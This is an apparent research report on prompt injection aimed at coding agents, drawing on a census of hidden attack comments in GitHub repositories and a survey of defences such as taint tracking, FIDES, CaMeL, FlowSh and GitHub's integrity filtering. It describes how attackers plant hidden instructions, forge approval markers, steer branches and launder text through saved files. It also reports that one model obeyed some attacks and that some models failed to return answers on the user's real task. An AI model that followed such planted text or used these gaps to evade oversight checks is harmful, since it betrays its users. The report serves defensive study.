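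These markers are plain text, so anyone who can comment can type one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 of them in 10 projects, each recording an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They didn't examine whether the agents and scripts that read these markers check who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a real marker. But one attacker falsely claimed, in a note posted in a Microsoft repository, that the issue had already passed review.

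An outsider's marker appears in the same discussion as the project's own markers and can look identical, so an agent can't tell them apart by location or format. But GitHub records which account posted each comment and how that account is connected to the project. Nakibly and Babo recommend that agents act on a marker only if a trusted account wrote it. They also recommend removing outsiders' hidden text before an agent reads it, while keeping hidden text from project members. Removing all hidden text would be simpler but would break projects that depend on their own markers.

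### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the 43 attacks could have worked by giving each one to five models, which played the kind of agent the attacker was targeting. The models used simulated tools that recorded their attempted actions without carrying them out. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models followed none.

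This also meant that the Claude models often didn't do the user's real task. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. That might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a project's agent from working.

The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. Luna's 8 out of 43 is compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 33%. Terra's 0 out of 43 is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%, so it doesn't contradict the 3.32% in OpenAI's tests. Luna's result is harder to reconcile with those tests, where Luna had the lowest rate of the three GPT-5.6 models. The two tests used different attacks and gave the agent different instructions, which was evidently enough to change which model looked safest.

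When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments, none of the models carried out an attack. This was almost certain, because the comments contained the attacks, and a model counted as obeying them only if it did something it didn't do when they were absent. The result confirms that filtering works on hidden comments, but gives no information about instructions in plain view.

### What the base rate supports

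With 43 attacks in 142.7 million items, there is one attack per 3.3 million. For an agent that reads 10,000 items chosen at random from this collection, the expected number of attacks is

10,000 ÷ 3,300,000 ≈ 0.003

which means that the agent has about a 0.3% chance of meeting even one. At the 4 to 15 file reads per task that Badertdinov and Golubev's data imply, 10,000 reads would take roughly 670 to 2,500 tasks. The same calculation for the READMEs, with 4 attacks in two million, gives 0.02 expected attacks in 10,000.

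Nakibly and Babo checked 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in a single week of October 2026, because attackers might prefer obscure new repositories to popular ones. They found no attacks, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about one in 83,000.

Developers and agents ordinarily open a README to find out how to run the tests without suspecting its author, and these numbers support that practice. A rule that made the agent stop whenever a text seemed suspicious would mostly interrupt people for nothing. In the census, the models labelled 1,019 items as attacks and human reviewers agreed with 32 of those labels, which is about 31 false alarms for every real attack.

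However, Nakibly and Babo collected the text from GitHub's servers, so the low rate is not due to the files being local. Such text is usually safe to rely on because very few people have tried to attack agents this way.

A risk that an individual developer can reasonably ignore may still justify a lot of engineering work by the company that makes the agent. If a million users each had an agent that read 10,000 such items, the agents would encounter an attack about 3,000 times, although many of those encounters would be with the same few issues.

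### Why the average can mislead

Attackers target some projects far more than others. The census found four attacks in Gemini CLI's repository. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, which had reached 28,901 there by the last attack. That is at least one attack per 7,200 items, about 460 times the GitHub average of one in 3.3 million. Most projects, probably including the web shop, must therefore be safer than average. For a well-known project that lets an agent read every new issue, the average is far too low an estimate of the risk.

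The census also covered only some of what a coding agent reads. It counted hidden text, so it would have missed a malicious setup step in plain view, like the ones Kao and colleagues planted in READMEs. It didn't include source code, commit messages, instruction files or installed packages. Several of the worst known incidents came through these other routes. For instance, the Miasma worm's files were in 123 repositories, while the attacks in issues and pull requests were in 32.

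The number of attacks also doesn't measure the number of victims. A malicious issue in a small repository may never reach an agent, but one bad release of a popular package can reach a great many machines. At its usual rate, Nx would have been installed about 140,000 times during the four-hour attack, though not all of those installs would have fetched the newest version.

### Why success rates and prevalence don't multiply

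Multiplying the 85% success rate by the frequency of one attack in 3.3 million items would not give the rate of successful attacks for any real agent. The 85% comes from setup steps that researchers planted in READMEs for a model from early 2025. The frequency comes from hidden comments that outsiders wrote in 2025 and 2026, mostly for automated agents on GitHub.

Even with better data, an estimate based on the average attack rate and the average success rate could be wrong, because attacks may be more common where agents are weak. An accurate calculation takes each item an agent reads and multiplies the chance that it contains an attack by the chance that this agent, doing this task, would carry the attack out. The sum of these products is the expected number of successful attacks.

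Suppose agents read a million items, ten of which are attacks. Half the items go to agents that always obey an attack and half to agents that never do, so the average success rate is 50%, and multiplying that by ten attacks gives five expected successes. But all ten succeed if the attackers have studied their targets and aim only at the agents that obey, and none do if they aim at famous projects that happen to use the agents that never obey. Real attackers seem to do some of both, since they read a project's set-up first but also favour the repositories of large AI companies.

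The replay comes closer to a usable estimate that combines how often attacks occur with how often they succeed, because it tested the attacks that the census had found. Eight attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, or about one for every 18 million of the 142.7 million items. This rate still assumes that each attack reaches the kind of agent it was written for. A developer's coding agent may never read the issue containing the attack, or may read it during a different task and with access to different secrets.

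How often attacks occur can also depend on how often they succeed. Attackers have little reason to write instructions that nearly every model ignores, so attacks may be rare partly because they seldom work. If a widely used agent became easier to fool, attacks would probably increase within weeks, and a rate measured in 2026 would no longer apply. The companies that run these agents could track the combined risk more directly by counting confirmed attacks and successful ones per million sessions.

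## Tracking the influence of untrusted content

A harness can record which tool calls a stranger's text could have influenced, and refuse the more dangerous of them. This lets it decide about each call individually, which it couldn't do from an average risk. The method works even if nobody recognises the attack, because the harness only needs a record of what the model has read, how trustworthy each text was and which actions could do serious damage.

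### Taint tracking in ordinary programs

Programmers have long used this method, called taint tracking, on ordinary software. Untrusted data enters a program at a source, such as a web form. Taint is a mark showing that an untrusted source influenced a value, and propagation rules determine how the mark spreads. For example, joining tainted text to clean text produces tainted text. A sink is an operation that untrusted data could make harmful, such as running a command. When a tainted value reaches a sink, the program stops or raises an alarm.

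The programming language Perl has a simple version of this tracking, called taint mode. When a programmer turns it on, Perl marks everything that comes from outside the program as tainted, including what the user types and the contents of files. Perl blocks the use of a tainted value in, say, a command or the name of a file to delete. To remove the taint, the programmer compares the value with a pattern, such as one that accepts only digits, and keeps the part that matches. Perl taints data from any file, so its designers evidently didn't think that being on the local disk made data trustworthy.

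Perl's rules miss some of a file's influence on a program. Suppose a program reads a word from a file and sets a variable to "delete" if the word is "yes". The file determined the variable's value, but Perl doesn't taint the variable because it contains none of the file's text. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. The gap matters a great deal for coding agents because they produce implicit flows all the time. A file can lead an agent to choose a command that shares no words with the file.

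*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to agents. It defines a source as any tool whose results may contain attacker-controlled text, and a sink as any tool that can affect security. A tool that reads a package's documentation would be a source, and a tool that runs commands would be a sink.

### Ordered labels

Information-flow control extends taint tracking from a single mark to a set of ordered labels. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. Each piece of data has a label, and a rule states which labels information may flow between. Any two labels also have a join, written ⊔, which is the label for data derived from both. An integrity label states how trustworthy the data's sources are, so the join of two integrity labels is the less trusted one:

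trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

A label can also be the set of people who might have written the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which A, B or C could have written one text, and B, C or D another. Any of the four could have influenced a text that combines the two, so the join of the labels is {A, B, C, D}. These labels are a simple form of provenance, and "trusted" and "untrusted" summarize them. Confidentiality labels instead list the permitted readers, and their join keeps only the people who may read both texts.

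In a 1977 report for the American research organisation MITRE, Kenneth Biba applied ordered levels to integrity. The basic rule is that low-integrity data must not influence high-integrity data or actions. Biba proposed several policies, which differ in what happens when a program encounters data less trustworthy than itself.

Under the strict policy, the program may not read the data at all. Under the low-water-mark policy it may, but its own level then falls to that of the data:

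new level = min(program's level, data's level)

From then on, the program can't change anything above its new level. Under the ring policy, the program can read anything without losing its level. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that programs process their inputs correctly, while the low-water-mark policy assumes that bad data may contaminate the programs that read it.

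Relying on a model's judgment, as OpenAI's Model Spec largely does, resembles the ring policy in that it works only as well as the model handles hostile text. Refusing to read untrusted content is much safer, and GitHub's integrity filtering takes a similar approach by withholding issues and pull requests written by contributors with too little standing in the project. But an agent that isn't allowed to open a package can't find out why the shop's code fails when it calls that package.

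Lowering the agent's level seems a better fit, because an agent often can't know whether it needs a file until it has read it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that lowers a "current label" in this way. If a program fetches a page from an untrusted website and then tries to write to something that requires the user's level of integrity, the system stops it with an error. The drawback is that an agent may do most of a job before it finds that it is no longer allowed to finish.

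### How FIDES labels an agent's context

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that applies these ideas to an agent's context. Leaving aside one feature for the moment, it works like this:

1. The harness labels the system prompt and the user's request as trusted. It labels each tool result according to the source.
2. When a result enters the context, the context's label becomes the join of its old label and the result's label. After n messages it is ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ, so one untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted.
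3. The model's reply gets the label of the whole context, because nobody can say for certain which parts of it the model used. This includes any tool call in the reply.
4. Before the harness carries out a tool call, a policy checks the label. Consequential actions, such as making a payment, require a trusted label. Another rule allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it.
5. If the check fails, the harness doesn't carry out the call. It tells the model so, and the model can try something else.

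This is the low-water-mark policy for a conversation. It also handles most implicit flows, because the label applies to the model's decision as well as to the words in the tool call. But with these rules alone, reading a single email from a stranger would prevent the agent from doing anything important for the rest of the session.

FIDES hides untrusted values from the planner, the model that chooses the next step. When a result would lower the context's label, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. If the user asks for the latest three emails to be sent to a colleague on Slack, the planner can pass the variable to the messaging tool without seeing the emails. The message is still untrusted, but the emails' contents did not influence the decision to send it or the choice of recipient.

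Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. For a summary, the planner can call an isolated model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into another variable. If the planner needs to know whether any email contains a meeting request, it can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and read only that answer. A hostile email could still cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no can't contain a new instruction, so a policy might let the planner act on it.

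Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without these restricted answers, on a benchmark called AgentDojo. It has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and 36 goals for an attacker. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted values reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. The ordinary agent also had no successful attacks when the checks were on, but the checks were costly. These are the shares of tasks each set-up completed when nobody was attacking:

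| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple averages are about 84% for the ordinary agent without checks, 42% for the same agent with checks, and 50% for FIDES. Hiding values therefore reverses some of the drop caused by the checks, but far from all of it. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that was better at working with variables, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

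The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in a field marked as trusted. People who use agents on their own files have no list of where attacks will appear.

The banking failures are the most relevant to coding. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the agent from making the payment described there. Costa and colleagues regard most of these failures as intended. A coding agent would have the same difficulty with the setup steps in a README, because reading them would make its context untrusted and the policy would then block it from carrying them out.

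### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates the planner from untrusted data more completely. A model writes the whole plan as a short program from the user's request alone, before any tool returns anything. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) explains that untrusted content can fill the program's variables but can't add actions or change the path through the program. The order of the steps is called the control flow, and the movement of values between steps is called the data flow.

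Suppose a user asks an agent to email meeting minutes to everyone listed in them. The plan is to find the minutes, extract the addresses and send the email. A stranger who has edited the minutes can't add a step that deletes files, but can add an address. CaMeL therefore also tags each value with its origins, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how CaMeL checks these tags at each tool call. A policy could block the agent from sending confidential minutes to an address that came from an editable document.

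A fixed plan may still contain branches, and untrusted data can determine which one runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A fake button can lead such an agent down a dangerous path that was already in its plan. CaMeL's tags can also miss implicit flows, a gap much like Perl's, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) acknowledges this for its own extension of the system. If an untrusted condition decides whether a variable changes, the variable may keep its trusted tag when it doesn't change.

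Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has no programming tasks. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents a defence for coding agents, objects that CaMeL fixes its plan at the start, while a coding agent has to adapt when a test fails. In the web shop, the developer doesn't know which file is at fault, so a plan written from the request alone can't name it.

A more general plan could run the tests, have an isolated model choose a file and correct it, save the result and run the tests again. That might fix the discount. But the isolated model would be writing code after reading strangers' text, and the last step of the plan would run that code. Keeping untrusted data out of the control flow gives much less protection when the data is itself a program. A manipulated summary of an email is usually just a bad summary, but a manipulated function can do anything the test process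 can.

### The failing-test session with labels

The web shop session shows how the labels would work on a coding task. It needs at least three integrity levels, because with only two, a teammate's code would have to share a level with either the developer's request or a stranger's package. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that two-level labels discard this kind of ordering, though they are easier to reason about. The levels here are:

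- User, for text the developer wrote.
- Team, for text that a teammate wrote or reviewed.
- Outside, for text that nobody on the team has reviewed.

The context takes the lowest trust level of anything the agent has read. The policy lets the agent edit the shop's code without asking as long as the context is at Team level or above.

| What the agent reads | Label of the text | Label of the context afterwards | May it edit the code? |
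|---|---|---|---|
| The request | User | User | Yes |
| Private settings | User | User | Yes |
| AGENTS.md | Team | Team | Yes |
| Test output | Outside | Outside | No |
| README | Team | Outside | No |
| Pricing file | Team | Outside | No |
| Currency helper | Team | Outside | No |
| Rounding package | Outside | Outside | No |

The agent loses permission to edit when it reads the test output, before it has opened any source files. The output is at the lowest level because any package in the run could have printed to it, and one did print a warning. The agent can still find and describe the mistake, but the developer has to approve the one-line correction. If running the tests also required the Team level, the developer would have to approve the second run as well.

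A harness might be able to separate the test runner's own lines from the rest of the output and give them the Team label. The policy would then let the agent correct the pricing file until it opened the rounding package. After that, the policy would block the same edit, even though the package had nothing to do with the mistake, because the context's label depends on what the agent has read, whether or not that material affected the edit.

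Now suppose the harness labels every file on the disk, and the output of every local command, as trusted. The context stays trusted through all eight reads and the policy never blocks anything, even if the publisher of the rounding package has hidden instructions in it. The tracker is following its rules correctly, but because the labels depend on location, no local file is ever marked as untrusted. The tracker can still react to a web page, but it will treat the same page as trusted if the agent saves it to a file and reads it back.

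### When everything becomes tainted

The most common practical objection to the more careful labels is that everything soon becomes tainted, a problem security researchers call over-tainting or label creep. A context's level can fall but never rise, and a coding agent reads so widely that its context will fall to the lowest level in almost every session. If the harness then asks the developer about each edit and command, the developer will get used to saying yes.

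One remedy is to be more selective about sinks. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends information-flow control to the commands an agent runs. Its system, FlowSh, runs each command in a sandbox, records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, and holds back the command's file changes until it finishes. The command's label is the join of the context's label and the labels of everything the command has read. FlowSh then checks the command's effects instead of trying to predict them from its wording.

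The policy that Kim and colleagues tested lets a tainted command write anywhere in the working folder except to certain protected files that can run code later, such as Git hooks. The correction to the pricing file would go through even at the lowest level. A change to a protected file would need approval. The Miasma worm used a file of this kind, the Visual Studio Code task. The policy also blocks tainted commands from sending private data to anyone not permitted to read it. Unlike a fixed limit on the agent's capabilities, this policy restricts the agent only after it has read something untrusted. Somebody still has to review edits to ordinary source files, because a tainted edit could contain malicious code.

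Kim and colleagues measured the cost on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. The agent ran on GPT-6.2 Sol and attempted each task three times:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Approval requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking, with approval for anything that might be unsafe | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Labels on the context only, with approval for every shell command | 67.8% | 9.4 |
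| FlowSh | 67.8% | 0.4 |

This result is weaker evidence of a solution to over-tainting than it appears, because the harness had labelled all the task files and everything from package repositories as trusted in advance. Only text from other websites could taint the agent. In the web shop, the same labels would mark the rounding package and the README as trusted. Terminal-Bench also contains no attacks, so this part of the study measured how little the tracker interferes when little is labelled untrusted.

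A second set of 17 tasks, mostly office work with some programming, is more informative because it has a mixture of labels. With nobody to approve requests, FlowSh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. With an imaginary user who always made the right decision, it completed 88.2% of all runs and made 1.2 approval requests per completed task.

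To test the worst case on these tasks, Kim and colleagues let the attacker dictate the model's output as soon as the model had read the planted text. FlowSh blocked all 40 attacks even with no user to approve or refuse its requests, while all 51 attacks succeeded against an agent with no restrictions. This protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the planted text. When there was a user to ask, in 39 of 45 attacks the first request was about the attack itself, so the user wouldn't have been worn down by harmless requests. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether real users would decide correctly.

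*Trident* (2026) describes a different remedy. Untrusted values stay sealed, as in FIDES. When the planner needs to learn something about one, the system counts how much information it reveals and deducts that from a budget, without lowering the planner's label. That could work well for paying an invoice, where the planner needs to know very little about the document. But a coding agent has to read hundreds of lines of the code it is repairing, and a budget large enough for that would probably also let an untrusted instruction through.

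### Isolating the influence of one text

Over-tainting would be less of a problem if the harness could work out which texts had influenced the model. In an ordinary program, an analyst can follow a value from one line to the next. A model combines everything in its context, and no line of code shows which parts it used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that for now the only safe assumption is that the output has the labels of all the inputs. Eventually every piece of data has every label, which makes the labels useless.

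In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to do better by looking inside the model. Most language models are transformers, in which information moves from one position in the text to another only through attention. If no later position attends to a passage, small changes to the passage can't affect the output. But a model often attends to text it doesn't use, and a passage that gets very little attention can sometimes determine the answer. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise which passages the model had used, and set it to miss about 1% of the real influences.

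At that setting, the classifier removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half, and no attack got past the policy. This is progress, but the 1% is an average over calls similar to the ones Xu and colleagues used to set the threshold, whereas attackers can keep changing their text until the classifier misses it.

The gain may also be modest. In the programs that Xu and colleagues examined, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, so most of the labels were correct. A coding agent's context probably contains more irrelevant text than these prompts, which programmers wrote for one purpose. Still, some apparent over-tainting accurately reflects how much strangers' text affects the agent's work.

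Influence is also not bad in itself. A failing test is supposed to change what the agent does, whoever wrote the test runner. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what influenced a decision and what supports it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. A tracker might show that the rounding package influenced the edit to the pricing file, but someone would still have to judge whether that influence was reasonable.

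NeuroTaint, a system Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, looks for influence after the agent has finished. It reads the session log and works backwards from each sensitive action, first checking the action for traces of untrusted text, including paraphrases. If it finds none, it uses a second model to predict whether the agent would have taken the same action if the untrusted text had been something neutral. This method can detect implicit flows, but it relies on the second model's prediction.

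To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called TaintBench, with 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is meant to influence a sensitive action. They compared the two systems by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms:

| System | Cases missed, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | F1 |
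|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 13 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 92 | 106 | 0.522 |

The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage. Cai and colleagues wrote the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark from other researchers, the two systems score almost the same, at 0.994 and 0.993. FIDES also raised no alarm in any scenario on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem with the set-up than with the method. Without those four, its F1 would be about 0.58. Many of its false alarms also reflect deliberate caution, since FIDES is meant to block actions that untrusted text might have influenced, whether or not it did.

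FIDES can stop a payment, whereas NeuroTaint can only explain afterwards why the agent made it. For a coding agent, an explanation helps when the damage is a bad edit, because the developer can undo the edit and find out which file led to it. It doesn't help much if the agent has already sent an access key to a stranger.

### Labels that don't survive on disk

Even a tracker that isolates influence perfectly can lose its labels when the agent saves its work to disk. Suppose the agent reads a stranger's README on Monday and summarizes it in a notes file, which a new session opens on Tuesday. If the tracker kept its labels only in memory, the new session has no record that the notes came from the README. A harness that trusts local files will then treat the notes as the user's own, which raises the text's integrity without anyone having checked it.

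*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that labels can also disappear when a model paraphrases or combines texts. It adds that distrusting everything derived from untrusted text would be safer but could prevent much of the agent's useful work. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that takes this safer approach for agents that continue from one request to the next. When an isolated model rewrites a text, the new version inherits the labels of everything that went into it, so an attacker can't make a hostile text trusted by having the model rewrite it.

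FlowSh stores the label with the file, in an extra field that many file systems support. The label survives a restart and applies to the file under any path, and an agent's command can't remove it. If Monday's agent wrote the notes after reading the README, Tuesday's agent would inherit the README's label as soon as it opened them. The Mark of the Web works similarly for downloads, but FlowSh also labels files the agent writes.

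These labels are rather coarse. FlowSh gives each file a single label and counts opening a file as reading all of it. The shop's tests open many files in node_modules, so their output and every file they write get the lowest label among the files they open. Searching the whole workspace has the same effect, even if all the matches are in the developer's own code.

Labels stored on one machine can also be lost when files are shared or edited. Git doesn't save these extra fields, so a colleague who pulls the agent's commit gets the text without its label. Some editors save a document by replacing the old file with a new one, which can lose the label even on the same machine. FlowSh gives unlabeled files a default label from its settings. In Kim and colleagues' example the default is untrusted, which is safe but treats a test the developer has just typed like a stranger's package. A default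 of trusted would spare the developer some prompts but allow Monday's problem to recur.

Taint also builds up over time. When the agent corrects the pricing file after reading the test output, the file takes on the Outside label, although a colleague wrote nearly all of it. The next session that opens the file has a tainted context, and whatever it edits becomes tainted as well. After a few weeks, most of the repository could be at the lowest level. To prevent this, the system needs endorsement, an act by a trusted person or process that raises the trust given to content someone else wrote. The teammate who reviews the correction in a pull request is already doing this, but their approval doesn't change the label on the developer's disk.

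## Judging content by its author and its reviewers

GitHub stores who approved each pull request, including the teammate's approval. Git keeps a name with every commit, and npm keeps fingerprints for packages and signatures for some of them. A harness could use these records to label a file instead of guessing from its folder. But some records are easy to fake, and even the reliable ones prove less than people tend to assume.

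### Four questions about provenance

A file's provenance comes down to four questions:

1. Who wrote it?
2. Has anyone changed it since?
3. How did the source code become this file? This matters most for packages, because the published files often differ from those in the repository.
4. Who has endorsed it?

Git records an author and a committer for each commit, but people type these names into their own settings and Git doesn't check them. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how an attacker took over the compression library xz. One sabotaged change lists the library's original maintainer as its committer. Cox thinks the maintainer probably missed a subtle typo, but can't rule out that somebody forged the committer name.

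A signed commit is harder to fake. The signer's computer calculates a signature from the commit and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the commit hasn't changed since. The check shows that somebody used that private key, but not who typed the text, since people also sign commits that contain a colleague's work or an agent's.

Sigstore lets people sign software without guarding a private key for years. The signer logs in to an account, or an automated build job presents a short-lived token, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the signature to that identity.

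An attestation is a signed statement about how a piece of software was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that covers such statements. A SLSA build attestation names the repository, the build job and the service that ran the job. Since version 1.2, the specification has also covered the history of the source code, and these newer records can include whether a commit met the project's review requirements (SLSA, 2026).

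| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Git's author and committer fields | Which names somebody entered | Whether the names are genuine |
| Signed commit | Someone with a certain key signed this exact version | Who typed the text, and whether anyone had stolen the key |
| Hash (fingerprint) in a lockfile | The package is the one npm recorded earlier | Who wrote it, and whether anyone has read it |
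| Sigstore signature | A certain account or build job signed the file | Who controlled the account or job at that moment |
| SLSA build attestation | Which repository and build job the package came from | Whether the source was safe, and whether anyone had tampered with the build |
| SLSA source attestation | Which review rules applied, and who took part | How carefully the reviewers read |

None of these records shows that a file is harmless. A hostile author who signs everything properly passes every check, and SLSA acknowledges that its specification doesn't address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. The records do narrow down who could have done the harm. If a file has a valid signature from a colleague, either the colleague approved that version or somebody got hold of the colleague's key.

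SLSA's guiding principles recommend tracing software back to its source code instead of trusting people, because people make mistakes, lose their passwords and sometimes turn malicious, whereas code is static and can be analysed. This is good advice for packages but less useful for a README, where the danger is a sentence that a model might obey, and no tool can reliably detect such sentences.

### GitHub's integrity filtering

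GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents as automated jobs in a repository, for example to sort new issues. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes detecting bad content as a cat-and-mouse game. Attackers learn to rephrase their text or split it across several fields, and maintainers have to keep deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. Integrity filtering therefore ignores the wording and filters items by their author's standing and whether a maintainer has endorsed them.

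GitHub defines five levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits in the project's main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators, pull requests from branches inside the repository, everything in a private repository, and items from trusted users and bots |
| Unapproved | Items from people who have contributed to the project before or are contributing for the first time |
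| None | Items from accounts with no history of contributing or no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Items from accounts that the team has banned |

The team chooses a minimum level for each workflow. A gateway between the agent and GitHub works out the level of every item in a response and removes those below the minimum before the model sees them. The gateway logs each removal with the author, the tool call and the reason, so maintainers can later find out what their agent missed. If a team sets no minimum, the gateway uses "approved" for public repositories and doesn't filter private ones.

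Maintainers can make exceptions for particular people and items, partly through GitHub's issue labels, which are tags such as "bug". The gateway starts from the level in the table and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the team's blocked list, the gateway always removes the item.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level drops to "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level rises to at least "approved".
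4. If the item has an approval label, the level rises to at least "approved".
5. Otherwise the level stays as it was.

Suppose a contractor on the trusted list reports a bug, and a maintainer labels the report as needing a security check. The team has set up that label for refusals, so the report drops to "none", and an agent with the default minimum doesn't see it.

Teams can also let reactions change an item's status. A thumbs-up or a heart from someone with enough standing then raises the item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or a confused face from such a person lowers it, by default to "none". According to GitHub Next, a disapproving reaction overrides trusted users, approval labels and approving reactions, and only the blocked list overrides it. This order is safer than the reverse because a single objection is enough to hide an item.

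Some of these endorsements are weaker than they look. People have always used a thumbs-up on GitHub to mean that they agree or have the same bug, and a maintainer may not remember that it now also lets an agent read the text. Authors can also edit their comments after an endorsement, and neither of GitHub's accounts describes a check for such edits, so an outsider might get a harmless comment approved and then rewrite it. A merged commit doesn't have this problem because nobody can change it without changing its identifier. But the "merged" level also covers merged pull requests, presumably including their descriptions, which reviewers may only have skimmed and the author can still edit.

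The levels also depend on a person's standing in a particular repository. Attackers own their own repositories, so an issue they open there would presumably count as approved. In Nakibly and Babo's census, 11 of the 43 attacks were in the attacker's own repositories. Teams can deal with this by listing which repositories the agent may read, but by default the policy covers every repository the job can access.

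GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter fails if someone takes over a maintainer's account, because comments from that account still count as approved.

### Files in a local checkout

Integrity filtering wouldn't help with the web shop, because it doesn't cover local files. GitHub says it filters the agent's tool calls to GitHub and the GitHub commands that a job's setup steps run before the agent starts. Its documentation doesn't mention files already on the disk, and a coding agent on a developer's laptop normally doesn't go through the gateway.

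This makes little difference in a workflow that starts from the main branch, since those files would have the "merged" level anyway. It matters more when a job checks out a stranger's pull request. The gateway would withhold the pull request if the agent requested it from GitHub, but the agent can read the same text from disk.

Another gap is that the filter for setup steps applies the minimum level but not the blocked list, the trusted list or the labels. If a team sets the minimum to "none" and blocks a spammer, a setup step could still fetch the spammer's comment and save it to a file for the agent to read.

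A harness could apply similar levels to local files by using Git to find which commit last changed each line and whether that commit is on the main branch. This works offline and takes little time. To find out who approved the change, the harness would have to query GitHub.

### Meta's filter by author-lineage

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that developers use "author-lineage" to filter everything a coding agent reads, wherever it is stored. People would review the filter's false positives so that the agent could still get that data. The proposal is part of a broader rule about which powers an agent may combine in one session. Meta's example is an internal agent that can change production systems and therefore shouldn't process untrustworthy text.

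Meta presents the example as hypothetical and doesn't define author-lineage. The term suggests a filter that traces a text back through its sources. A filter that checked only who last saved a file would miss a stranger's paragraph that an employee had pasted in.

A company's internal agent is about the easiest case for such a filter, because the company knows its employees and controls their accounts. But most companies' software contains open-source packages by people the company doesn't know. The filter must either hide those packages from the agent or rely on employees to vouch for them, and employees have seldom read the packages they vouch for.

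### The failing-test session with provenance

Suppose one harness applies GitHub's levels to the web shop's files with the minimum set to "approved". A second, stricter harness admits a file only if Git lists no author from outside the team. In this version of the session, the agent has also saved a GitHub discussion, including a stranger's comment about the discount, in a notes file.

| What the agent reads | Location-based trust | GitHub's levels | Team authors only |
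|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it |
| README | Admits it | Admits it | Excludes it, because outsiders corrected small errors |
| Pricing file | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it |
| Currency helper | Admits it | Admits it, because a teammate merged it | Excludes it |
| Rounding package | Admits it | Excludes it | Excludes it |
| Test output | Admits it | Excludes it, because it has no recorded author | Excludes it |
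| Stranger's comment in the notes file | Admits it | Excludes it | Excludes it |

Judging by provenance clearly works better than judging by location for the stranger's comment. The comment is as untrustworthy on the disk as it was on GitHub, and both provenance rules treat it that way. This requires the harness to record which account posted the comment when it saves the file.

Both provenance rules also make the task impossible, because the agent can't repair a failing test without seeing the output. Filtering works for comments and issues because an agent can often do without any particular one. Here a harness would do better to let the agent read everything and use provenance to decide which actions the text can authorise. The agent could learn from the test output that the discount is missing, but the harness wouldn't accept that output as authorisation to install a new package.

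Judging content by its provenance is no better than judging it by its location when a maintainer merges third-party code without reading it. If the web shop copied the rounding package into its own repository, a teammate might approve several thousand lines after glancing at the list of files. Under GitHub's levels, the package would count as "merged", which ranks above a comment a maintainer wrote by hand. The package would pass even the stricter rule, because Git would list the teammate who committed the copy as its author.

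### The maintainer who attacked xz

A reviewer who does read everything may still be the attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan compromised xz, software included in many Linux systems, after more than a year as one of its maintainers. The compromised version would have let an attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

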